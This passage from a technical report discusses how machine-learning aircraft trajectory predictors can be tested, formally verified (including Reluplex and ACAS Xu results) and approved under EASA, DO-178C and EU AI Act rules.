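A physics-based predictor is a more promising backup because it does not depend on recorded flights in the same way. It can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose it fails on five inputs in 1,000, five times as often as the learned primary, but on only 2 per cent of the inputs where the primary fails. Both then fail together at a rate of 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, which is 40 times lower than with the similar backup in the earlier example. However, there will be more disagreements in which the backup is wrong, so the system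 needs a good rule for when to switch to it.

When both predictors fail, it matters whether they fail in the same way, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out. Comparing two wrong forecasts reveals a problem if they are 10 miles apart, but not if they match.

Engineers also have to keep the physics-based and learned predictors separate during development. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes a weather model that adds a learned component to a physics-based one. At the lowest atmospheric level, the learned component cut errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere by 46.3 per cent when trained on ERA5, but increased them by 2.4 per cent when trained on estimates made with the physics-based model itself. Higher up, training on those estimates still gave more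 than half of the improvement. A learned trajectory predictor could similarly reproduce the physics-based predictor's errors if engineers trained it on tracks that the physics-based predictor had filled in or corrected.

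## Testing and proof before a predictor enters service

Before a predictor enters service, engineers can test it and, for some requirements, prove that it always meets them. Tests on recorded or simulated flights give failure rates for similar traffic. A proof covers every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody thought to test, but the requirement must be exact. Neither method is enough by itself, because the most dangerous failures should be too rare to measure by testing, and nobody can specify exactly where an aircraft ought to be in ten minutes.

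### Splitting the recorded flights

The basic test uses flights that engineers keep out of the training data. How they choose these flights strongly affects the result. Suppose they cut each track into overlapping windows of 86 reports, as Petit and colleagues did for FlowATC, and each window starts one report after the previous one. Neighbouring windows then share 85 of their 86 reports. If engineers assign windows to training and testing at random, the model will have trained on near-copies of the test data. Assigning whole flights to one set or the other prevents this.

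The test flights should also come from a different period than the training flights, which FlowATC's did not. The fairest test uses later months, preferably including other seasons, because a predictor in service always forecasts days after its training.

Because flights on the same day share the weather and the runways in use, they also make a test set look larger than it is. If each day contributes m windows and the errors of any two windows from the same day have correlation ρ, then n windows give about as much information on the average error as

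n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. FlowATC's final test had 63,016 windows from 12 days, or about 5,250 a day. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce this to the equivalent of about 1,200 independent windows.

A single average also depends on the mix of flight phases in the test. The A320 model of Jarry and colleagues had a mean altitude error of 62 metres in a test dominated by level flight. If an approach control unit's traffic spent 60 per cent of its time descending, 30 per cent climbing and 10 per cent level, the same errors in each phase would average 138 metres. With results by flight phase, users can calculate the average for their own traffic. Results by look-ahead time are equally necessary, because errors grow as the model predicts further ahead.

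### Missed conflicts and false alerts

For conflict detection, an error matters only if it moves the forecast distance between two aircraft across the alert threshold. A large error may be harmless if the aircraft will pass 40 miles apart, while a small one can hide a conflict. The table assumes that errors in the forecast distance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nautical miles.

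| Alert threshold | Chance of missing a pair that will pass 3 miles apart | Chance of a false alert for a pair that will pass 8 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 16% | 7% |
| 6 miles | 7% | 16% |
| 7 miles | 2% | 31% |

A tool can reach almost any miss rate if it gives enough false alerts, so engineers need to report both rates together. They can't calculate these rates from the average error for single aircraft, because the errors of two aircraft can cancel or add up. If a wrong wind forecast shifts both predicted positions 2 miles east, the predicted distance between the aircraft is still right, but errors of 2 miles in opposite directions can change it by 4 miles.

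Recorded traffic is hard to use for this test because controllers have already resolved nearly all the conflicts in it. If a tool correctly forecasts a conflict but the controller turned one of the aircraft, the two pass safely in the recording, and the forecast is counted as a false alert in a naive test. Engineers can instead shift recorded flights in time so that their paths conflict. This creates artificial encounters between real tracks, although the tracks still contain turns that controllers ordered because of other traffic.

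If a tool detects all of 300 independent conflicts made this way, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such conflicts. Much lower failure rates are almost impossible to demonstrate with the same statistics.

### The limit on what testing can show

Suppose a predictor fails at random at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−pT). To rule out a rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a predictor with that rate would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

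e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years for one system running continuously. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. The test hours must also represent operating conditions, so testing only in good weather would not be enough.

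The classic statement of this problem is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A copy that only just met this requirement would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies under test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

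Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the failure rates measured after each bug fix to predict the rate after the next one. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. These models suit learned predictors even less, because retraining to correct one failure changes parameters throughout the network and may cause new failures elsewhere.

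Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year with Bayesian statistics. If testers start with no opinion about the failure rate (a flat prior), then after T hours without failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

T / (T + s)

A predictor that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through a second year. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only claims of relatively modest reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while another states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

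Butler and Finelli allow one theoretical exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. Computers can replay recorded flights faster than real time, but testing a daily traffic-flow forecast this way would still require more than 400 million different days of traffic, and no archive holds more than a few thousand.

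Counting the hours of every aircraft helps somewhat. Airspace with 100 aircraft around the clock produces 876,000 flight hours a year, so it would take 34 years to accumulate 30 million. However, the resulting failure rate would be per flight hour, and at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour that airspace would have a failure about every 11 years. The hours are also not independent, because aircraft in the same storm tend to have the same forecast problems.

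### Replies to the testing argument

None of the usual replies disputes the arithmetic. They change what the test has to show.

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose reviews and experience with similar software make them 90 per cent sure that a predictor's failure rate is practically zero, and they think that otherwise it is one in 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours without failure, a hundredth of the 30 million, the probability that the predictor is the bad kind falls from 10 per cent to

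0.1 · e⁻³ / (0.9 + 0.1 · e⁻³) ≈ 0.6 per cent

But if the bad kind fails once in a million hours, the same test leaves a 7.6 per cent probability that the predictor is bad, only slightly lower than before the test. The result depends heavily on the initial assumptions. They are hard to justify for learned predictors, because no reviewer can inspect millions of parameters one by one, and experience with one trained version applies only partly to the next.

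Simulation can produce rare events more often than they occur in traffic. Let p(x) be the frequency of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) its frequency in the simulation. Engineers then weight each simulated failure by the ratio of the two:

failure rate = average of [failure(x) · p(x) / q(x)]

where failure(x) is 1 if the predictor fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 includes an emergency descent, and the predictor misses the conflict in 1 per cent of these. A simulation of 10,000 emergency descents would contain about 100 misses, enough to estimate their contribution at one in a million encounters, give or take 10 per cent. Random simulation would need 100 million encounters to produce as many. The estimate is only as good as the figure of one in 10,000 and the simulated behaviour of the crews, and it omits any dangerous situation that the engineers did not think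 of.

The most practical way to make testing feasible is to give the predictor a less critical role. Suppose a dangerous outcome must occur less than once in 10 million hours, and the controller and safety nets together catch all but one in 1,000 bad forecasts. The predictor may then fail once in 10,000 hours. Showing that it meets this limit takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten sites could collect in about four months. Engineers also need evidence that the one-in-1,000 figure holds when the predictor fails. A false aircraft position could affect the predictor, the controller's display and the ground safety net at the same time, which would make the calculation far too optimistic.

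### Fault injection, stress tests and worst-case searches

Failure rates in ordinary traffic reveal little about rare faults, so engineers also introduce faults deliberately. They freeze the altitude, delay messages or add drift in recorded tracks, then compare the missed conflicts and false alerts with those from the unaltered tracks. The results support a claim of fault tolerance because each applies to a fault of a specific type, size and duration. For example, a predictor might detect 299 of 300 conflicts with good data and 296 when the altitude freezes for 30 seconds during a climb.

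Combinations of faults are the main difficulty in testing. The seven kinds of accidental fault described earlier, at five sizes and four durations, in climb, cruise and descent, make 420 cases. Testing each case on 300 conflicts takes 126,000 runs. Pairs of different faults need about 7.6 million runs, and groups of three need about 250 million. A fast predictor might make it practical to test all the pairs, but engineers would have to choose which groups of three to test.

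Stress tests give the predictor correct data about difficult situations, such as a line of thunderstorms, a sudden runway change or an emergency descent. Recordings of these are scarce, so engineers often have to generate the tracks in a simulator. If the simulator and the predictor share the same assumptions about pilots, the test will miss errors in those assumptions.

In a worst-case search, a program repeatedly alters a track to make the forecast worse, while staying within the limits of realistic flight and plausible sensor error. The gradient method described earlier is one way to do this. If engineers retrain the predictor on the failures the search finds, they need to run the search again, because those failures no longer test the new model.

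A failed search is weak evidence, since a better search might have succeeded. For a given set of inputs,

largest error found ≤ true worst error ≤ bound from a proof

Closing the gap from above requires formal verification.

### How a proof bounds every output

Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with a function called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A verification program starts with a range for each input. Layer by layer, it calculates a range for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take, ending with a range that contains every possible output.

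Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. If the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5, this range is too wide to prove it, because it allows for both terms being positive at once, which never happens. The program can split the input range at zero. For x above zero, the second term is zero, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x below zero, the first term is zero, and y again lies between 0 and 1. Together, the two cases prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one at a time could not do.

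Each ReLU may need a split like this, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Practical tools avoid most of the splits by calculating tighter ranges.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The standard test case is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions but does not predict trajectories. From the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, it recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The designers calculated this advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have limited memory, researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that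 take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs, which are scores for the five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Reluplex looks for an input that violates a requirement. It treats the network as a set of equations and temporarily lets some ReLUs have inconsistent values. It then repairs these values one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs. If it proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds for the whole input set. Katz and colleagues used it to test ten requirements.

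| Requirement | Networks tested | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, in two situations | 42 each | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
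| 5 to 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 violations of requirement 2 resulted from a fault in the requirement. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The violation among requirements 5 to 10 was a real defect, because a network's advice differed from that of the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

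Katz and colleagues also checked how much the inputs could change from five chosen points without changing the advice. At one point, the proof took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, but four hours when each could change by up to 0.1. At another point, Reluplex found that changing the inputs by up to 0.05 could change the advice, and proved that changing them by up to 0.025 could not.

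### From single pieces of advice to whole encounters

These proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice for several minutes will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters under the generous assumptions that sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed the advice at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

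Bak and Tran started from every possible near-collision, meaning a horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude, and divided these into about 1.27 million groups. A program then worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any group could have begun with the aircraft more than 10 nautical miles apart. To make this manageable, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. Whenever the program found a near-collision, they replayed the encounter without the rounding.

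The program usually found a genuine near-collision within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it when the network turned it back into the faster aircraft's path. Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft it controls flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), but only for the version with rounded inputs.

They also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each of two kinds of encounter.

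| | Both aircraft stay at the same altitude | Altitude difference shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per 1.5 million random simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a near-collision, all random simulations | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a near-collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulations, more than nine in ten batches of that size would contain none. Researchers had originally evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, though with sensor noise and more realistic manoeuvres. An unsafe system could have produced no near-collisions in a test of that size.

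*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks networks that advise climbs and descents, with no limit on how long the encounter lasts, and reports regions of inputs that violate the safety conditions. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calculates guaranteed limits on the share of inputs for which requirement 2 fails. For three ACAS Xu networks, it narrowed these limits to a margin of less than 0.7 per cent within an hour. The calculation treats all inputs as equally likely, so its result is not a failure rate in real traffic. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) obtained mostly tighter limits for the same requirement than ProbStar, an earlier method.

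### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that includes the ten ACAS Xu requirements as 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, producing 139 proofs and finding 47 violations. Reluplex had needed more than four days of computing for its 41 proofs of requirement 1.

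The contest also includes a problem set closer to trajectory prediction. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings. Like a trajectory predictor, they take a time series and output a number rather than a choice. Some requirements limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. This is encouraging, but the networks are convolutional and each estimates one quantity, whereas FlowATC predicts 43 future reports.

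Transformers are harder to verify, because they multiply values that all depend on the input and use more complicated functions than the ReLU. The two transformers in the contest have only two and three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify small images with about 60 per cent accuracy, and the requirements allow each colour value to change by only 1/255. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, supports recurrent networks and transformers, and Ladner and colleagues cite 2026 research that aims to verify large GPT models. Even for ordinary image classifiers, the best tool solved only 38 of 60 problems in a set chosen to include very hard ones.

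Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished newcomer did so 955 times. Rounding is one cause of errors, because many methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's results are not strictly guaranteed because it also rounds.

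One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested ways to shorten such proofs on ACAS Xu and five other problem sets. These included every contest set that the proof-producing version of the Marabou verifier could reasonably handle, but not the larger image networks.

### Proof for a trajectory predictor

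Researchers could compare the ACAS Xu networks' advice with the original table, but a trajectory predictor has no such reference. The same past track can lead to different futures, so no network can meet a requirement that the forecast always lie within a mile of the true position.

Engineers can still prove partial requirements. One is the opposite of the definition of an adversarial sample:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

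One requirement might be that moving the latest position by up to 450 metres, the most that passed the radar check in an earlier example, never moves the two-minute forecast by more than 1 mile. Others might be that the predictor never forecasts an impossible climb rate, or that a higher reported speed never shortens the forecast path. A predictor could meet all of these requirements and still forecast straight flight for an aircraft that is about to turn.

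*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) deals with a simpler version of the same difficulty, because the researchers knew the target path, whereas the designers of a trajectory predictor do not. The drone's network outputs a continuous control command, and safety means staying close to the target path, so the researchers had to define requirements in terms of deviation from that path.

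A proof also applies only to the input set that engineers choose. If each proof covers a box that spans 2 per cent of the range of every input, covering all combinations of five inputs takes 50⁵, or about 313 million, boxes. For FlowATC's 258 inputs, the number of boxes has 439 digits. Most of those boxes contain tracks that no aircraft could fly, but describing exactly which tracks are possible is hard. In practice, engineers would prove requirements for inputs close to a sample of recorded tracks, and the proofs would not cover flights unlike those in the sample.

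Proving a property of FlowATC would be difficult even for a single box of inputs. Its large version has 20.7 million parameters and applies its network 20 times for each forecast. If each application made the calculated ranges 10 per cent too wide and the excess carried over, the final range would be 6.7 times its correct width. The random noise that starts each forecast adds more inputs. The contest's problem format has supported requirements with several applications of the same network only since 2026. No proof for an aircraft trajectory predictor of this size seems to exist. The 2020 models of Hashemi and colleagues take only five inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do. If their plain deep network is also similar in size to those networks, current tools could probably determine the true worst effect of a small input change on it.

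Engineers can also design a predictor to make proof easier. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. For a trajectory predictor, this might mean adding a short conventional program after the network to cap the predicted climb rate at what the aircraft type can achieve. Engineers could prove that the program enforces this limit without analysing the network. The predictor could still forecast a climb that is within the limit but that the aircraft never makes.

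## Approval rules for machine learning in aviation

Before a predictor can influence air traffic, an aviation authority has to decide how much evidence from tests and proofs is enough. For conventional software, authorities and industry agreed on the main rules decades ago. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed proposals, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have turned them into final rules.

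### Conventional software

Testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation needs, so authorities accept evidence of a disciplined development process instead. The worse the effects of a failure would be, the stricter the process must be. The table shows the five levels of DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
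|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
| None | E | 0 | No set amount |

DO-278A adapts the same approach to ground systems and has six levels.

Suppose a conflict detection tool must give an alert when two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Engineers divide this requirement into more detailed ones, and programmers write code for each. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Records link every requirement to its code and tests, and reviewers follow the links in both directions to find requirements that have no test and code that serves no requirement and so may do something nobody intended.

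At level A, three tests are enough for this alert. It must trigger when the predicted distances are 4 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. It must not trigger if only the horizontal distance is changed to 6 miles, or if only the vertical distance is changed to 1,500 feet.

These records show that the software meets its written requirements, but not whether any requirements are missing. The UK system would have kept running in August 2023 if it had been required to set aside any flight plan with an impossible exit point.

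### Where tracing breaks down

The code that compares the two distances can remain conventional even if a neural network makes the forecasts. The forecasts themselves are difficult to approve because no written requirement specifies when FlowATC should predict a left turn, and engineers cannot identify which of its 20.7 million parameters produce that prediction.

Code coverage, the share of the code that tests execute, also becomes almost meaningless. A program that runs a neural network consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, so a single forecast can execute nearly every statement, and a badly trained model would get the same coverage score as a good one.

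In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that breaking down requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying such systems.

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. When the agency first consulted on the idea, Aviation Today (2021) quoted it as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples also performs adequately on data it has not seen.

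### EASA's proposals so far

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A trajectory predictor that warns a controller about a conflict is at Level 1, and one that also turns the aircraft under the controller's supervision is at Level 2.

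| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (Levels 1 and 2) | 6 March 2024 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (Levels 1 and 2) | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (adds Level 3) | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September |

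EASA's 2024 concept paper describes its objectives as usable, but not as definitive or detailed guidance. Applicants can use them until formal rules exist, and EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects.

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, would turn the general objectives into detailed specifications. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA (2026) says Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules). Issue 02 already covers the type of technique used in a predictor like FlowATC, which is trained once on recorded flights.

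The second proposal matters more for trajectory prediction, because it is supposed to fit the general specifications into the rules for each area, including air traffic management. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. EASA had not issued it as of 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and there is no sign that it did so by early December. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for this phase, so publication in 2027 would still fit that plan.

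### Learning assurance for a conflict detection predictor

Consider a learned predictor that forecasts 10 minutes ahead for one en-route control centre and supplies a tool that alerts controllers to conflicts.

Developers of a trajectory predictor first have to define its intended function, stating which decisions it may influence and what nobody should use it for, such as last-minute collision avoidance. They also need a measurable requirement, such as missing fewer than 1 per cent of conflicts and giving no more than two false alerts an hour. A safety assessment then determines how serious a missed conflict or a false alert would be, and therefore how much evidence they need.

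The next step is to define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the model is meant to work. For this predictor, the domain might specify altitudes above 24,500 feet, a position report at least every five seconds, certain aircraft types and the current route structure. The developers could exclude thunderstorms, but controllers would then lose the tool when they are busiest. Some conditions, such as airspace closures, are hard to recognise from the model's inputs. If the domain excludes days with a closure, the system needs a separate source of information about closures.

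The data requirements follow from this domain. The data should be complete, meaning that they include every relevant combination of conditions, and representative, meaning that the combinations occur in realistic proportions. Eight altitude bands, eight wind directions, four route configurations and three weight classes give 768 combinations. An archive of 10,000 flights would contain an average of 13 flights per combination, and probably none for many combinations.

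Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If one flight in 10,000 makes an emergency descent, a representative archive of 10,000 flights contains about one. Developers need far more examples to train and test the model on such descents, but adding them makes the archive less representative. They can keep separate datasets for completeness and representativeness, or give the added flights less weight when they calculate overall failure rates. They also have to document where each track came from and how they checked it.

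During training, the developers record the model design, the settings and the reasons for choosing them. For this predictor, they would have to justify using a squared-error loss, because it produces averaged paths that could hide a conflict. They should also repeat the training from different random starting points. If the share of missed conflicts varies from 0.5 to 3 per cent between runs, one good result is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

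They verify the trained model with the test methods in the previous section and report results for separate parts of the domain as well as the average.

Implementation can change a model that has already passed its tests. Engineers often store numbers with less precision to make a model run faster. If they represent positions across 120 nautical miles with 8-bit numbers, which have 256 possible values, neighbouring values are about 0.47 nautical miles apart. They therefore have to repeat the tests on the computer and software that will be used in service. If a large model is too slow for a busy centre, they might have to replace it with a smaller, faster one, which would need its own verification.

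After approval, monitoring checks whether the model's performance or the incoming data have changed. If the developers retrain the model, they have to verify it again.

One of the concept paper's worked examples is a similar trajectory predictor, in which machine learning supplies climb and descent rates. EASA states that the worked examples apply its guidelines only partially, so they do not amount to a complete approval.

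### MLEAP and the problem of generalisation

EASA left some of the methods for meeting its objectives to MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project that the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded. The project studied how to assess whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model is robust and generalises to new data. EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance feasible.

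Generalisation shows how hard it can be to turn an objective into a guarantee. Suppose a model takes up B bits of storage and developers train it on n independent examples from the same distribution as the traffic in service. A standard result from learning theory says that, with probability 1 − δ,

failure rate in service ≤ failure rate in training + √[(B · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

At 32 bits per parameter, B is about 662 million for the large version of FlowATC. With its 1.15 million training windows and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 14. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee places no limit on it. For the last term to stay below 0.01, a model trained on the same number of windows could have only about ten parameters.

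Researchers have derived tighter bounds, and testing on separate flights gives a much more useful bound. But these guarantees also assume that future traffic resembles the sample, so they do not cover distribution shift.

### From the AI Act to aviation law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. In aviation, they apply mostly through aviation law. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section.

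In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. The original Article 108 already included air traffic services and equipment, and the additions include the rules for air traffic controllers. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the change as a technical correction and notes that existing aviation authorities keep their role.

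The Omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Neither date applies directly to a predictor in a control centre. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure lists road traffic but not air traffic, and Article 108 requires further aviation rules before the requirements apply to the predictor. The timing therefore depends on when the Commission and EASA finish those rules.

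A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, limits the term "safety component" to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency. A conflict detection tool probably qualifies even if it only advises the controller, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. A predictor sold only for reducing arrival delays probably does not. The same model could therefore qualify or not, depending on the purpose its provider declares.

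### Rules for ground systems and for aircraft

Most established certification practice concerns aircraft equipment. The manufacturer shows that the equipment's design meets certification specifications, and the authority can add a special condition when the specifications do not cover a new technology. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes this approach because the specifications it considers, which are for small aeroplanes, do not adequately cover machine learning. Such a condition does not apply to a trajectory predictor in an air traffic control centre.

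Ground software in the EU comes under different rules. Regulation 2017/373 requires an air traffic service provider to assess the safety of changes to its systems, whether or not they involve AI. Under separate equipment rules from 2023, a tool that helps controllers separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA, while a provider can issue its own statement of compliance for many flow-planning tools. The same trained predictor could therefore face a stricter procedure when used for conflict detection than for flow planning.

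*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rules, lists the 2017 regulation and the 2023 equipment rules among those EASA intends to amend. A separate EASA rulemaking task covers regular updates to the detailed specifications for ground equipment. Until EASA makes the amendments, a provider has to combine the existing ground rules with non-binding guidance on machine learning.

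A joint industry standard is meant to help with both ground and aircraft systems by setting out a development process. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American engineering society SAE calls it ARP6983. Their joint group published a statement of concerns about using AI in safety-related aviation systems in 2021. The standard was still unfinished in June 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from an open-source software project, gave the end of the year as the planned publication date, but there is no sign of a published version by early December.

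In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a regulation or a means of approval. It favours starting with low-risk uses and working within existing safety rules. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. A fixed predictor is easier to assess because the tested version is the one that runs. As of December 2026, the FAA does not seem to have turned the roadmap into binding rules for machine learning. The FAA runs air traffic control itself, so a system such as SMART goes through the agency's internal safety processes, not the certification process for an aircraft manufacturer's product.

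### Information security

Deliberate manipulation falls under Part-IS, a separate set of European rules on information security risks that could affect aviation safety. The rules apply to air traffic service providers, airlines and other aviation organisations. According to Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, they require regular risk assessments and protective measures, and broadly apply from February 2026.

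Part-IS places duties on the organisation but sets no tests for a model, including tests for poisoning or adversarial samples. A provider that identifies poisoned training data as a safety risk has to deal with it, but protecting the training archive against intruders would not keep out false broadcasts that the provider's own receivers record.

The industry security standards leave a similar gap. ED-202A covers aircraft, and ED-205A covers ground systems for air traffic management. ED-205A gives providers and suppliers a process for identifying threats and showing that their protections are adequate. A threat assessment can include false surveillance data or a corrupted model, but the standard sets no limit on how far a small input change may move a forecast.

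Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly calls for high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. In aviation, Article 108 requires the Commission to take this requirement into account when it writes rules, so the requirement does not directly bind the supplier of a predictor. EASA's concept paper treats information security separately from learning assurance, and lists a joint EUROCAE and RTCA working group on aviation security among the groups whose standards may supply methods of compliance. EASA also intends to amend Part-IS for AI.

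Spoofed satellite navigation could go unexamined in both processes. The security team may treat it as a surveillance fault, because the provider's computers are secure and the message does come from the aircraft. The team testing the model may consider it a security matter, because the false positions are deliberate. The safety assessment needs to assign this case explicitly to one of the two teams.

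### Is the framework sufficient for advisory tools?

The case for the framework is strongest where a bad forecast mainly causes delays. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A flow-planning predictor that delays six flights unnecessarily does not need the same evidence as software that controls an aircraft. Rudnyk and colleagues also measured errors of several miles in existing predictors. If a learned predictor misses fewer conflicts than the current tool without giving more false alerts, rejecting it because it lacks a complete proof could leave controllers with the worse tool.

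Even without exact limits, applying the framework would reveal weak evidence. For example, the six models in the 2020 study by Hashemi and colleagues would fail at the first step because they have no stated requirement to meet.

The label "advisory" is less reassuring for conflict detection, because a controller can check an alert by looking at the two aircraft, but a missed conflict produces no alert. The more controllers trust the tool, the less likely they are to find the missed conflict themselves. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

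The main objection to the framework is that it requires properties without specifying an accepted way to demonstrate them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), another DLR study, points out that EASA defines objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, but no regulatory guidelines cover which tools and methods to use.

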